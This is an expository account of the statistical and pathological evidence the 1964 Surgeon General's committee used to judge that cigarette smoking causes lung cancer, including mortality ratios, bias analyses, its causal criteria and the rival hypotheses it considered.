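The seven studies included Dorn's study of veterans and Hammond and Horn's Cancer Society study in nine states. Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill ran the British study, and Hammond ran a second Cancer Society study in 25 states. Two teams in California and one in Canada ran the other three.

In the table, the last three columns cover lung cancer deaths among cigarette smokers.

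| Men studied | Usable replies | Months followed | Observed deaths | Expected deaths | Mortality ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British doctors | 34,000 | 120 | 129 | 6.4 | 20.2 |
| Men in nine US states | 188,000 | 44 | 233 | 23.4 | 10.0 |
| US veterans with government life insurance | 248,000 | 78 | 519 | 43.3 | 12.0 |
| California men in nine occupations | 67,000 | about 48 | 138 | 8.7 | 15.9 |
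| California members of the American Legion | 60,000 | about 24 | 98 | 19.9 | 4.9 |
| Canadian veterans on pensions | 78,000 | 72 | 317 | 27.1 | 11.7 |
| Men in 25 US states | 448,000 | about 22 | 399 | 41.5 | 9.6 |
| **All seven** | **1,123,000** | | **1,833** | **170.3** | **10.8** |

The groups had little in common. The California team chose its nine occupations because it suspected they carried an unusual risk of lung cancer. In the nine-state study, Cancer Society volunteers each asked ten white men aged 50 to 69 to fill in a questionnaire. Together the seven studies covered about 3.8 million person-years (one person-year is one man followed for one year) and 65,000 deaths from all causes.

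### Putting the data in the same form

Six of the seven teams had collected a lot of data since they last published, so Cochran and the staff, who included Benjamin Carroll, a biostatistical consultant, could not rely on the published results alone. Only the nine-state study had ended, and its main figures were already in print. The investigators sent the committee their latest data, some of it in reports written for the committee.

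This gave the committee more deaths to count and let it tabulate them the same way for every study. But a reader in 1964 could not check most of the figures against a published paper. The committee partly made up for this by printing the observed and expected deaths from each cause in each study.

In all seven studies, each man reported what he was smoking when he enrolled, but men smoked cigarettes, cigars and pipes in every combination. The committee concentrated on four groups: men who smoked only cigarettes, cigarettes and something else, only cigars, or only pipes. It mainly compared current smokers of cigarettes alone with non-smokers.

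For deaths from particular diseases, that comparison was not possible in the two California studies and the 25-state study, which only had figures for all cigarette smokers, including men who had quit and men who also smoked pipes or cigars. In the studies that counted these men separately, their lung cancer ratios were lower than those of men who still smoked cigarettes alone. Including them therefore probably made three of the seven lung cancer ratios too low.

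The committee's stated policy was to attach importance only to results that the studies generally confirmed. It did not grade the studies or give the better ones more weight.

### How the expected deaths were calculated

The committee worked out the smokers' expected deaths separately for each five-year age class and then added them up. In symbols, let *x* be the non-smokers' deaths in an age class, *y* the smokers' deaths, and λ the smokers' person-years divided by the non-smokers'. The expected deaths in that class are λ*x*, and the mortality ratio is

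R = (sum of *y*) ÷ (sum of λ*x*).

In the 25-state study, smokers greatly outnumbered non-smokers among men aged 45 to 49, so λ was 3.85. Each non-smoker's death at that age therefore added 3.85 expected deaths among smokers, compared with only 0.96 at ages 75 to 79. The 16 lung cancer deaths among non-smokers gave a total of about 41 expected deaths among smokers. Smokers actually had 399, so the ratio of observed to expected deaths was just under 10.

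The committee then added the observed and expected deaths across the seven studies, which gives 1,833 ÷ 170.3 = 10.8. (One passage in its cancer chapter has 10.4, but the totals in the table give 10.8.)

The committee admitted that this way of combining studies is open to criticism, because the largest studies dominate the total and the true ratio may differ from one population to another. It therefore also reported the median of the seven ratios, 11.7, which counts every study equally. Leaving out any one study changes the combined ratio little, keeping it between 10.3 and 11.5.

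The individual ratios vary much more, from 4.9 to 20.2, partly because few non-smokers died of lung cancer. The British figure depended on three such deaths. With one more, the ratio would have been about 15 instead of 20, and with one fewer, about 30. Even for the 25-state study, the committee calculated a range of about 5 to about 21, allowing for chance alone. "Roughly ten" therefore describes the result better than 10.8. But chance cannot explain why all seven studies found a ratio of nearly 5 or more.

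A single ratio can also hide differences between ages. The committee warned that the ratio could equal 1 even if smokers died more often than non-smokers before 60 and less often afterwards. That did not happen in these studies, but the ratio for deaths from all causes did fall with age. In the 25-state study, it was 2.33 for men in their forties and 1.22 for men in their eighties.

### From a ratio to a number of deaths

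If R smokers die for every one expected at non-smokers' death rates, then R − 1 of those R deaths are excess, a share of (R − 1)/R. For lung cancer, R is 10.8, so the excess share is 9.8 ÷ 10.8, or about 91 percent. This amounts to 1,663 of the 1,833 lung cancer deaths among smokers.

When the ratio R is large, an error of several points in it has little effect on the share. The share would still be 81 percent if the true ratio were half as big, and 95 percent if it were twice as big.

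Reading the 91 percent as deaths due to smoking requires assuming that the smokers would have died at the non-smokers' rates if they had never smoked, and that the studies measured both groups' rates correctly. The first assumption would be false if, as the constitutional hypothesis holds, smokers were prone to lung cancer anyway.

The figure applies only to smokers. The share for a whole population is lower and depends on how many people smoke. Alberg and colleagues credit the calculation of this share to the epidemiologist Morton Levin. Suppose that half of 2,000 men smoke, and that 1 in 1,000 non-smokers dies of lung cancer. There will be 10.8 deaths among the smokers and 1 among the non-smokers. The smokers' excess of 9.8 deaths is 83 percent of the total of 11.8.

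Coronary artery disease shows why a large ratio is different from a large number of deaths:

| Cigarette smokers in the seven studies | Lung cancer | Coronary artery disease |
|---|---|---|
| Observed deaths | 1,833 | 11,177 |
| Expected deaths | 170 | 6,431 |
| Mortality ratio | 10.8 | 1.7 |
| Excess deaths | 1,663 | 4,746 |
| Excess as a share of smokers' deaths | 91% | 42% |

The coronary ratio was less than a sixth of the one for lung cancer, but coronary disease accounted for almost three times as many excess deaths. It was common among non-smokers too, so a moderate increase in its death rate added more deaths than a much larger proportional increase in the rarer lung cancer. In every one of the seven studies, coronary disease contributed most to the smokers' excess deaths and lung cancer came second. The smaller ratio was also much easier to attribute to something other than smoking,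 so the committee was more cautious in its conclusion about coronary disease.

### Amount smoked, age at starting, and stopping

Four studies had enough deaths to break down the lung cancer ratio for current smokers of cigarettes alone:

| Cigarettes a day | British doctors | Nine states | US veterans | Canadian veterans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10 | 4.4 | 5.8 | 5.2 | 8.4 |
| 10 to 20 | 10.8 | 7.3 | 9.4 | 13.5 |
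| 21 to 39 | 43.7 (all over 20) | 15.9 | 18.1 | 15.1 (all over 20) |
| 40 or more | | 21.7 | 23.3 | |

The ratio rises at every step in all four. It also rises in the California occupational study, from 8.3 at about five cigarettes a day to 28.7 at about forty. The number of cigarettes may not explain the whole increase, because heavier smokers also tended to start younger and inhale more deeply. The committee could only partly separate the effects of these habits, since each further division of the data left fewer deaths in each group.

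The prospective studies had useful figures on age at starting only for deaths from all causes. Men who had started smoking before 20 died at about twice the rate of non-smokers, while those who had started after 25 died at a rate about 35 percent higher than non-smokers. Early starters also smoked more, but the difference remained among men who smoked the same amount. For lung cancer, the committee had to rely on retrospective studies. In one from Finland, 17 percent of the men with lung cancer had begun smoking before age ten, as had 6.5 percent of the comparison group.

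The all-cause ratio rose less consistently with the number of years a man had smoked. Among American veterans, it rose from 0.92 for those who had smoked for less than 15 years to 1.88 for those who had smoked for 35 years or more. But Canadian veterans who had smoked for less than 15 years had a slightly higher ratio than those who had smoked for 15 to 29 years.

Men who had stopped smoking cigarettes before they enrolled had a lung cancer ratio of 4.8 in the four studies that reported it. Among British doctors the ratio was 8.4 for those who had stopped within the last ten years and 5.0 for those who had stopped earlier. In the nine-state study, however, only men who had stopped more than ten years earlier had a lower ratio than current smokers.

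This comparison is complicated by men who quit because they were already ill. In the nine-state study, men who had smoked a pack or more a day and had stopped within the past year had an all-cause mortality ratio of 2.69, compared with 2.02 for those still smoking. Stopping is unlikely to have caused the higher ratio. In the 25-state study, more than 60 percent of recent quitters gave a disease or physical complaint as one of their reasons for stopping. Counting people who quit because they are ill makes stopping look less beneficial than it is, so this bias cannot explain the lower ratios of men who had stopped long before.

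### Who was in the studies

None of the seven groups was a random sample of American men, and all had lower death rates than white American men in general. In the 25-state study, the yearly death rate was 12.8 per 1,000 for non-smokers and 19.2 for men who smoked a pack or more a day, compared with 22.9 for white men nationally. The committee found such differences surprisingly large. Hammond and Horn had investigated the gap in their own study and attributed it to volunteer recruiters passing over sick men and favouring better-off ones.

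If the studies favoured healthy people equally among smokers and non-smokers, the ratio would stay about the same. It would be too high only if they favoured healthy people more strongly among non-smokers. For this bias alone to produce a ratio of about 11, the studies would have had to miss about ten of every eleven non-smokers who were going to die of lung cancer, while still including the smokers who were going to die of it. A volunteer could recognise an acquaintance who was already ill, but not one who would develop a tumour five years later. The bias should also fade over time, but the Advisory Committee reported that the link with lung cancer had grown stronger in several studies.

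The choice of men did limit how widely the result applied. The committee acknowledged that extending the result to other men required a judgment that nobody could verify, although the seven groups together covered a wide range of men and places.

Extending the combined analysis to women was harder. Only the Legion study and the 25-state study had enrolled large numbers of women, and neither team had tabulated the women's results. The evidence on women therefore came from retrospective studies, though leaving women out cannot distort a ratio calculated for men.

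### Men who did not reply

Five studies had a definite list of men to contact. The share who sent back a usable answer was 56 percent in the Legion study, 57 percent among Canadian veterans, 68 percent among British doctors and 85 percent in the California occupational study. Among American veterans it was 68 percent at first and 85 percent after a second questionnaire. Nobody could calculate a response rate for the two Cancer Society studies, because the volunteers had picked the men themselves.

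Berkson had shown how this could create a false association. In his example, smokers and non-smokers have the same death rate, and half of the very sick in both groups refuse to take part. Healthy smokers refuse more often than healthy non-smokers. The non-smokers who refuse are therefore mostly sick, which makes the remaining non-smokers look exceptionally healthy. The smokers who refuse include many healthy men, so the refusals lower the death rate among the remaining smokers less. With 71 percent replying, smokers appear to die at 1.5 times the non-smokers' rate.

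The committee thought the reasoning was sound but the numbers were extreme, because they required the non-smokers who refused to have died at more than 38 times the rate of those who replied. It did its own calculation using evidence from the veterans' study, where the men who answered only the second questionnaire gave some idea of what the men who never replied were like. In 1958, non-smokers who had answered only the second questionnaire died at 1.35 times the rate of those who had answered the first.

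The committee assumed that 32 percent of the men did not reply, that somewhat more of these were smokers, and that the death rate in the whole group was 10 percent higher than among those who replied. It also assumed that smokers who did not reply had a death rate 10 percent above that of smokers who did. Here is that method applied to a reported ratio of 10, with the rate for non-smokers who replied set at 1:

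| | Non-smokers: share of all men | Non-smokers: death rate | Smokers: share of all men | Smokers: death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replied | 34% | 1.00 | 34% | 10.00 |
| Did not reply | 14% | 2.36 | 18% | 11.00 |
| Everyone | 48% | 1.40 | 52% | 10.35 |

The men who replied have an average rate of 5.5, so the whole group must average 6.05 and those who did not reply about 7.2. The smokers among those who did not reply have a rate of 11, so the non-smokers among them must have a rate of 2.36. The true ratio of smokers' to non-smokers' rates is then 10.35 ÷ 1.40, or about 7.4. The committee concluded that a reported ratio of 10 might be too high by 3.

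It also tried a harsher assumption, that smokers who did not reply were no more likely to die than those who did. This lowers the ratio to about 5.6, at which 82 percent of smokers' lung cancer deaths would still be excess deaths. For the association to disappear under that assumption, non-smokers who did not reply would have to die of lung cancer at about 32 times the rate of those who did, a far larger difference than any in the veterans' data.

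Non-response is a bigger problem for small ratios. The committee estimated that a ratio between 1 and 2 might be too high by 0.3. If the ratio of 1.7 for coronary disease should have been 1.4, about a third of the excess deaths would disappear.

### Errors in smoking histories and death certificates

The studies got most of their information on smoking from a questionnaire that each man filled out once. Some men listed as smokers later quit, and some listed as non-smokers took up cigarettes. These changes made the two groups more alike, which lowered the ratio of smokers' death rates to non-smokers'. The committee judged that errors in smoking histories had, on balance, made the ratios too small, so these errors cannot explain a ratio of 10.

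Errors in the reported number of cigarettes could make the gradient look steeper or shallower than it is. If some men guess too high and others too low, the increase in the ratio for each extra cigarette looks smaller than it is. The committee gave the reported increase as B/(1 + *h*), where B is the true increase and *h* is the share of the variation in reported smoking that is due to error. If *h* is 0.25, the reported increase is 80 percent of the true one. But if heavy smokers consistently report fewer cigarettes than they smoke, each extra cigarette looks more harmful than it is, though the ratio would still rise with the amount smoked.

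The cause of death came from death certificates, which doctors sometimes get wrong. Random mistakes would usually pull the ratio towards 1. Doctors may also have looked harder for lung cancer in smokers, or put it on their certificates more readily, which is more worrying because it would make the ratio too high.

Two comparisons count against this as the main explanation. In the British study and both Cancer Society studies, the investigators asked the certifying doctors for further evidence when a certificate mentioned lung cancer. Together, those three studies give a ratio of 10.7, and the four that relied on routine certificates give 10.8. If doctors had wrongly attributed smokers' deaths to lung cancer, the records would also show too few deaths among smokers from some other cause. Yet smokers had more deaths than expected from nearly every other cause, and the shortfall in the one exception,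 cancer of the intestines, was only about 28 deaths.

### Other differences between smokers and non-smokers

Confounding would have been possible even with perfect records. Three studies compared the all-cause ratio in places of different sizes and found little difference between cities and the countryside. Only the 25-state study measured much else, recording more than 20 other characteristics, including education, religion, alcohol, exercise and exposure to hazards at work. Within each of 71 subgroups, Hammond compared non-smokers with men who smoked more than a pack a day and inhaled. The smokers' death rate was at least 1.57 times that of the non-smokers in every subgroup.

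He also paired each cigarette smoker with a non-smoker of similar height, education, religion, drinking habits, type of residence and exposure at work. Over about 22 months, 1.64 percent of the smokers and 0.88 percent of the non-smokers died.

These checks used deaths from all causes, so they are weaker evidence about lung cancer than one might assume from the number of subgroups. They also barely addressed inherited differences. Hammond came closest by comparing men according to how long their parents and grandparents had lived. The ratio was 1.99 for men from long-lived families and 2.30 for men from short-lived ones.

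## How the five criteria were applied to smoking and lung cancer

Smokers died of lung cancer at about 11 times the rate of nonsmokers, but this mortality ratio alone could not explain why. In Chapter 9 of its report, the Surgeon General's Advisory Committee on Smoking and Health addressed that question by applying its five criteria and then considering the rival explanations.

### Consistency

The committee had 29 retrospective studies from nine countries, the first from 1939 and the last still unpublished in 1963. (LeMaistre and colleagues give the number as 37, but the committee's own table lists 29.)

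In the earliest of these studies, the German researcher Müller compared 86 men who had died of lung cancer in Cologne with 86 healthy men of the same ages. There were 83 smokers and 3 non-smokers among the dead men, or about 27.7 to 1, and 72 smokers and 14 non-smokers among the healthy men, or about 5.1 to 1. Dividing the first odds by the second gives an odds ratio of 5.4. For a rare disease, this ratio estimates how many times as high the risk is for smokers as for non-smokers, provided that both groups are typical of the people they represent.

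Later researchers varied almost every part of this design:

- **Patients.** The number ranged from 43 men in Massachusetts cancer clinics to 2,356 people in parts of England and Wales.
- **Comparison groups.** Some researchers used healthy volunteers, some used hospital patients with other diseases, and some used random samples of the population.
- **Smoking histories.** These came from interviews, postal questionnaires, relatives of the dead and routine hospital records.

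Every study of men found more heavy smokers and fewer non-smokers among the lung cancer patients than in the comparison group. The only contrary result came from an American study in which 83 percent of the women with lung cancer were non-smokers, compared with 73 percent of the other women. Half of the women with cancer in that study did not respond.

Since the studies had different weaknesses, no single mistake could easily explain them all. The most obvious possible mistake was that patients misremembered how much they had smoked, but the committee had three pieces of evidence against this. In one American study, the hospital took smoking histories before anyone had diagnosed the cancer. In British research by Doll and Hill, patients whom doctors had wrongly suspected of having lung cancer described smoking habits like those of the comparison group. And when Kreyberg sorted tumour slides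 from 933 British patients without knowing their histories, he found that smoking was much more closely linked to some cell types than to others. Exaggeration would not easily explain this difference, because patients would not have known which type they had.

Berkson had a different objection, arguing that studies of hospital patients would contain too many smokers if smokers with lung cancer went to hospital more often than non-smokers with the disease. But nearly everyone with lung cancer went to hospital, and Berkson conceded that this made the bias small.

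The studies agreed less well on the size of the effect. *Two Surgeon General's reports on smoking and cancer* pooled the usable retrospective studies and got an odds ratio of 5.4, half the ratio from the prospective studies. The individual retrospective results ranged from 0.8 to 35.4. Part of the gap probably comes from the comparison groups. Many were made up of hospital patients, who smoked more than healthy people because smoking was associated with several other diseases too.

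The committee also dismissed two studies of tobacco workers, who smoked heavily but did not have unusually high death rates. The researchers had compared the workers with the general population, which includes people too ill to hold a job, and had not compared smokers with non-smokers within the factories. According to *Two Surgeon General's reports on smoking and cancer*, the American Tobacco Company had conducted the studies. These objections would apply regardless of who had paid for the research.

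Agreement among so many studies did not answer Fisher's complaint that they all shared one flaw. The committee acknowledged that results would be this consistent if smoking caused lung cancer, but also if some unknown bias affected every study. It found such a bias hard to imagine, unless it came from a trait that people inherited or acquired early in life.

### Strength

The committee pointed out that such a trait could account for a nine- or tenfold risk only if it was at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers. The committee relied on a few lines of mathematics in the 1959 review by Cornfield and his colleagues.

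Suppose that smoking is harmless and that a hidden factor X multiplies the risk of lung cancer by *r*. Let *p*₁ be the share of smokers who have X, and *p*₀ the share of non-smokers who have it. The ratio of the smokers' risk to the non-smokers' risk is then

R = [1 + *p*₁(*r* − 1)] ÷ [1 + *p*₀(*r* − 1)].

Rearranging this gives

*p*₁ ÷ *p*₀ = R + (R − 1) ÷ [*p*₀(*r* − 1)].

The last term is positive if X raises the risk and R is above 1, so X must be more than R times as common among smokers as among non-smokers. X must also multiply the risk by at least R, since even if every smoker had X and no non-smoker did, the ratio would equal only *r*.

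With R at 10.8, at most about 9 percent of non-smokers can have X, because otherwise more than 100 percent of smokers would need to have it. If 5 percent of non-smokers have X and it multiplies the risk by 50, then 74 percent of smokers must have it. Researchers would be unlikely to overlook a trait with such a large effect and such an uneven distribution. For American veterans who smoked at least 40 cigarettes a day, R was 23.3, so X would have to be more than 23 times as common among them as among non-smokers.

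Coronary disease, with a ratio of 1.7, is far easier to explain in this way. A factor that multiplies the risk by 5 would produce that ratio if 20 percent of non-smokers and 52 percent of smokers had it. Stress or a sedentary job might plausibly be that much more common among smokers.

The calculation assumes that the studies measured the ratio correctly, and it does not rule out X, but it made Fisher's suggestion testable. The committee noted that nobody had yet found a factor that much more common among smokers.

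### Specificity

Of the five criteria, smoking met specificity least well, because the prospective studies had linked it to so many diseases. Berkson and other critics argued that such a wide range of associations probably showed only that smokers differed from nonsmokers in other ways.

The committee first used specificity in a different sense, to mean how reliably the disease predicts the exposure. A pathologist who finds certain changes in a lung can almost always predict that the patient had tuberculosis, whereas a stiff neck with fever and vomiting can come from any of several viruses. The committee rated lung cancer highly on this measure, stating that about 90 percent of lung cancer in men was associated with cigarettes. For coronary disease, it gave a figure of 61 to 64 percent.

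The committee did not explain how it got these percentages, but they match R ÷ (R + 1), where R is the mortality ratio. This formula gives the smokers' share of deaths if there are equal numbers of smokers and non-smokers. A ratio of 1.6 gives 61.5 percent and a ratio of 9 gives 90 percent. A harmless habit, with a ratio of 1, would still be "associated" with half of all deaths from any disease. The percentages therefore add no information to the mortality ratios, and the committee was counting the strength of the association a second time as a different criterion.

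It then answered the critics directly with three points:

1. Many of the links with other diseases were too weak to support any conclusion.
2. Tobacco smoke contains many substances, and even a single pure substance can harm several organs.
3. Smokers did not have an excess risk of every cause of death, which made the excess more meaningful where it did occur.

The second point is right and would have been a sufficient answer. The third is weak, because smokers died at least slightly more often than nonsmokers from nearly every cause.

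The mortality ratios for different cancers are stronger evidence against the idea that smokers are just frailer people. In the seven prospective studies, the ratio was 10.8 for the lung, 5.4 for the larynx, 4.1 for the mouth and 3.4 for the oesophagus, but only 1.9 for the bladder, 1.4 for the stomach and 1.3 for the prostate. The ratios are highest in the organs that smoke touches first, and frailty alone would not explain that pattern.

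The committee concluded that the association had "a high degree of specificity". It would have been more accurate to write that smoking met this criterion poorly and that this mattered little. In practice, the committee seems to have given specificity little weight, since *Two Surgeon General's reports on smoking and cancer* found that the committee did not mention it when judging cancers of the larynx, oesophagus and bladder.

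### Temporal relationship

Men usually began smoking at about 18 or 19 and developed lung cancer decades later. The committee wrote that this seemed to meet the criterion that the cause come before the disease, "at least superficially". It hesitated because cancer develops slowly, so a tumour found at 60 could in principle have begun as a few abnormal cells before the patient's first cigarette. The nineteenth-century pathologist Julius Cohnheim had proposed that cancers grow from such early remnants. The committee replied only that nobody had produced evidence of this in smokers.

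The Committee had some evidence against the idea that lung cancer begins before people start smoking, but did not use it here. Oscar Auerbach, a pathologist at a veterans' hospital in New Jersey, had examined the airways of 35 children under 15. He found minor changes in the lining about as often as in adults who had never smoked, but none of the thickened patches with abnormal cells that he saw in smokers. If those patches are an early stage of lung cancer, they seem to appear after people start smoking.

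Even a perfect record of timing would not have answered Fisher, since a person's genes come before both his smoking and his cancer.

### Coherence

*Two Surgeon General's reports on smoking and cancer* notes that the committee gave more space to coherence than to any other criterion.

Lung cancer had become much more common as cigarette smoking spread. The Department of Health and Human Services (1982) puts American lung cancer deaths at 18,300 in 1950 and slightly more than 41,000 in 1962. Doll had compared cigarette consumption per head in 11 countries in 1930 with men's lung cancer death rates in 1950, allowing 20 years for tumours to develop, and found a correlation of 0.73. The United States had a lower death rate than expected from its consumption, perhaps because Americans threw away more of each cigarette. Discarded butts averaged 30.9 millimetres there, compared with 18.7 in Britain.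 The committee rightly called such comparisons the crudest kind of evidence, since countries differ in many ways besides smoking.

The difference between the sexes was more informative. Critics had asked why men died of lung cancer so much more often than women if women smoked too. In a 1955 survey that Haenszel and others ran with the Census Bureau, 67.5 percent of American women had never smoked, compared with 22.9 percent of men. Women had taken up cigarettes in large numbers only in the 1920s and 1930s, and half of the women over 65 who smoked had started after age 39. In Britain, men had five times as many lung cancer deaths as women, but correcting for smoking reduced this to 1.4 times. Among American non-smokers, the men's rate was 1.33 times the women's, so something other than smoking probably accounts for a small part of the difference.

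Lung cancer was also more common in towns than in the country, and differences in smoking explained only part of this. The British epidemiologist Percy Stocks found that non-smokers in towns died of lung cancer at 2.3 times the rate of non-smokers in the country, but that heavy smokers died at the same rate in both. Smokers had much higher rates than non-smokers wherever they lived, so the excess in towns suggested a cause in addition to smoking, not instead of it.

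The committee saw the greatest coherence in the dose figures. The risk of lung cancer rose with the number of cigarettes smoked and was lower among men who had quit. Seventh-day Adventists, who seldom smoke, had only 10 percent of the lung cancer cases expected from the rates in a comparison population.

Several findings fitted less well:

- **Inhalation.** If smoke causes lung cancer, people who inhale it should have more of the disease. Doll and Hill found no difference in their 1952 study. Four other retrospective studies did find one, but in two of these it shrank as people smoked more, until among the heaviest smokers inhaling hardly seemed to matter.
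- **Social class.** Lung cancer was more common among the poor. In New Haven, the lowest economic class had 40 percent more of it. Poorer men smoked more, but in the American data the difference looked too small to explain the excess.
- **The larynx.** Cigarette smoke passes through the larynx on its way to the lungs, yet cancer of the larynx had risen only slightly while cigarette sales soared.

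The committee admitted that it had no immediate explanation for the results on inhalation, and suggested that a more objective measure might help. This was reasonable, because Hammond found that 93 percent of men who smoked cigarettes said they inhaled, and some heavy smokers among the rest probably inhaled more smoke than they realised. But the suggestion was a guess, and it allowed the committee to keep its theory despite a result that did not fit. Later evidence supported the guess, and the Department of Health and Human Services listed inhalation among the measures of exposure that raised the risk.

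For the larynx, the committee proposed that declining use of pipes and cigars, which are more strongly linked to laryngeal cancer than to lung cancer, had offset the rise in cigarette smoking. It did not test this explanation either. The committee reported these discrepancies openly, and they were small compared with a tenfold ratio.

### Auerbach's slides

Auerbach's work was a different kind of evidence from the population studies, because he looked at the tissue in which lung cancer begins.

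A normal airway has a thin lining topped with cilia, tiny hairs that sweep out mucus. Auerbach and his colleagues took sections of the windpipe and bronchi from 402 dead men and examined them without knowing who had smoked. They recorded where the cilia were missing, where the bottom layer of cells had multiplied, and where cells had large, dark or misshapen nuclei. The worst change short of invasive cancer was a patch several cells deep with no cilia and only abnormal cells.

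The table shows how often they found such patches. The 72 former smokers are in addition to the 402 men.

| Group | Men | Slides with a patch made up entirely of abnormal cells |
|---|---|---|
| Never smoked regularly | 65 | 0% |
| Former smokers | 72 | 0.2% |
| Up to half a pack a day | 36 | 0.3% |
| Half a pack to one pack | 59 | 0.8% |
| One to two packs | 143 | 4.3% |
| Two packs or more | 36 | 11.4% |
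| Died of lung cancer | 63 | 14.3% |

In a later comparison, Auerbach's team matched 35 non-smokers with 35 cigar smokers and 35 cigarette smokers of similar age, occupation and residence. The patches appeared in none of the sections from non-smokers, 0.3 percent of those from cigar smokers and 12.8 percent of those from cigarette smokers.

These figures follow the death rates closely. They also avoid several objections to the prospective studies, since findings from tissue slides don't depend on a doctor's guess at the cause of death. But Auerbach could examine each man's tissue only after death, so he could not watch a patch turn into a tumour and instead inferred the sequence by arranging different men's tissue in order. Milder thickening of the lining also occurred in non-smokers with pneumonia, and such changes can reverse.

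### The questioning in Toronto

On 26 May 1963 Burdette, Farber and Furth questioned Auerbach and five other specialists at the University of Toronto. They thought the meeting important enough to suspend their rule against detailed minutes, and a reporting firm produced a 223-page transcript. LeMaistre and colleagues quote it at length, so this session is much better documented than most of the committee's work.

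Burdette had opened the discussion with sceptical questions. He asked what evidence connected the abnormal patches with lung cancer, whether the patches matched the findings on how much people smoked, and why tobacco on the skin so seldom caused cancer there.

Norton Nelson, the New York University scientist who was moderating, ended the morning's discussion of animal research by saying that researchers had only four or five animal studies of how lung tumours develop, all incomplete.

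In the afternoon, Auerbach claimed that the changes he saw in smokers' airways were the same ones that occur as lung cancer develops. Burdette asked how often non-smokers had these changes, and Auerbach said he had found them in none. In reply to Hamill, he confirmed that he had also found no squamous cell cancer, the most common type in smokers, in any non-smoker.

Farber asked whether something that does not cause cancer could produce the same changes in animals. If ordinary irritation could produce them, the patches might show only that smoke irritates the lungs. Auerbach did not reply, but Marvin Kuschner, a pathologist who produced lung tumours in rats, said that healing tissue could look similar soon after an injury. Farber pressed him on whether he meant isolated cells or a whole area in which every nucleus was abnormal. Kuschner later said that he had seen the full patches in animals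 given carcinogens, but not in his untreated animals.

This answer was helpful but did not fully address the question, because untreated animals do not show what a harmless irritant would do. Kuschner also warned that "precancerous" could mean either tissue already becoming cancerous or tissue in which cancer sometimes starts, and the group agreed not to use the word without defining it.

Farber, Furth and Hamill later spent three days reviewing Auerbach's slides and other evidence, and recommended that the committee rely on his work. LeMaistre and colleagues write that the group in Toronto agreed he had established how smoking leads to lung cancer. The committee's report is more cautious, and its wording fits the transcript better. It describes the significance of the changes as "not fully understood" and concludes that some of the advanced patches are "probably premalignant".

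Kuschner also told the meeting that a pathologist cannot tell from looking at a tumour whether tobacco or radiation caused it. The slides could show how smoke might plausibly cause cancer, but only population studies could show how many cancers arose that way.

### What animal experiments could show

Little's objection about the failed inhalation experiments still held in 1964. Mice that breathed cigarette smoke developed bronchitis and some abnormal cells, which went away when the exposure stopped. One team painted tobacco tar on dogs' windpipes and reported an invasive cancer in one of 137 animals, but nobody had confirmed the result.

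Researchers had more success with other tissues. Tar from cigarette smoke caused skin cancer in mice and rabbits, and about 20 percent of rats developed tumours after weekly injections of the tar under the skin. The smoke contained several hydrocarbons known to cause cancer, but the amount of the best known, benzo(a)pyrene, could explain only a few percent of the tar's effect, so researchers did not fully understand why the tar was so potent.

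Other substances could also cause lung cancer in animals. In Toronto, Arthur Vorwald described lung cancers in rats and monkeys that had inhaled beryllium compounds. Philippe Shubik had put benzo(a)pyrene into the windpipes of hamsters without producing cancer, but when he ground it with fine iron oxide dust and gave the mixture weekly, squamous cell cancers appeared within about 12 weeks.

Some of the missing evidence came from people who worked with soot and coal tar, which contain hydrocarbons of the kind found in tobacco smoke. Chimney sweeps in the eighteenth century often developed cancer of the scrotum from soot, and workers who handled coal tar developed skin cancer, usually after 15 to 25 years.

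The animal experiments showed that smoke contains substances that can cause cancer and that lungs are vulnerable to such substances. They did not show that inhaling smoke, the suspected cause, produces lung cancer. This negative result was weak evidence that smoke is safe for humans, though an opponent could call it a serious gap in the case against smoking. Laboratory animals live only a few years and do not smoke as people do, while lung cancer in men usually follows decades of smoking.

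### The constitutional hypothesis

Fisher's theory was the only rival explanation that could account for the whole association, and the committee responded to it at the greatest length. His supporters had two kinds of data to support it.

The first evidence on Fisher's theory, that the same genes influence smoking and cause lung cancer, came from twins. Identical twins had similar smoking habits more often than fraternal twins did, and the findings on twins raised apart were compatible with a genetic influence. This supports the claim that genes affect who smokes. Testing whether the same genes cause lung cancer required the twins' medical histories, and the committee found that nobody had recorded enough of them. The decisive comparison would have been between identical twins of whom only one smoked, because both would have the same risk of lung cancer if Fisher was right.

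The second kind concerned personality and physique. Studies described smokers as more neurotic and athletic, and as drinking more alcohol and black coffee. The committee thought many of these studies were poor and some were contradictory. Smoking might also have caused some of the traits. More importantly, nobody had shown that the traits predicted lung cancer among people with the same smoking habits.

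The committee then argued that the theory required too many coincidences:

1. Lung cancer had risen steeply within 50 years in many countries. Human genes could not have changed so fast, or in the same way everywhere at once.
2. Tobacco tar caused cancer in animals. If Fisher was right, its presence in the lungs of people with lung cancer was an accident.
3. Cigarettes went mainly with lung cancer, and pipes and cigars more with cancers of the mouth and larynx. The theory would need one constitution for each pairing.
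4. Men who stopped smoking had less lung cancer than men who continued. The theory would need another set of genes that made people both able to stop and resistant to the disease.

The fourth argument is the weakest. Men who quit were self-selected, just as smokers were, and the committee conceded that the ability to stop might be partly genetic.

The first argument is much stronger, although Fisher's supporters could reply that some new feature of modern life was causing cancer in people whose genes also inclined them to smoke. But then genes alone would no longer explain the rise in lung cancer. The new factor would also have to be as closely tied to lung cancer as cigarettes are and to have spread alongside them, and the committee knew of no such factor.

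It proposed that inherited or early influences lead some people to smoke, and that the smoke then causes cancer in those who are susceptible. This explanation accounts for the twin data as well as Fisher's theory does, and it accounts for the rise in lung cancer much better.

### Air pollution, occupation and better diagnosis

The other rivals could each explain some lung cancer, but not why smokers had so much more of it.

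Of the suggested causes other than smoking, air pollution had the strongest evidence. Geoffrey Dean, who studied immigrants in South Africa, thought that living in polluted towns was the main cause. The committee reread his figures and found that country of origin doubled the death rate among men with similar smoking habits, while smoking multiplied it by 3 to 20 among men of the same origin. In an unpublished mathematical model, Stocks attributed about a third of men's lung cancer deaths in Belfast to smoky air and two thirds to cigarettes. For Dublin, he put the shares at 25 and 75 percent. The committee rightly treated these estimates as rough illustrations, but they suggest that pollution was a real, though secondary, cause.

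**Occupation** certainly caused lung cancer in some men. Nickel refinery workers had five times the lung cancer risk of other workers nearby, and chromate workers and uranium miners also had more lung cancer than expected. Researchers had not asked these men about smoking, so nobody knew how much it had contributed. But there were too few such workers to account for a national increase in the disease.

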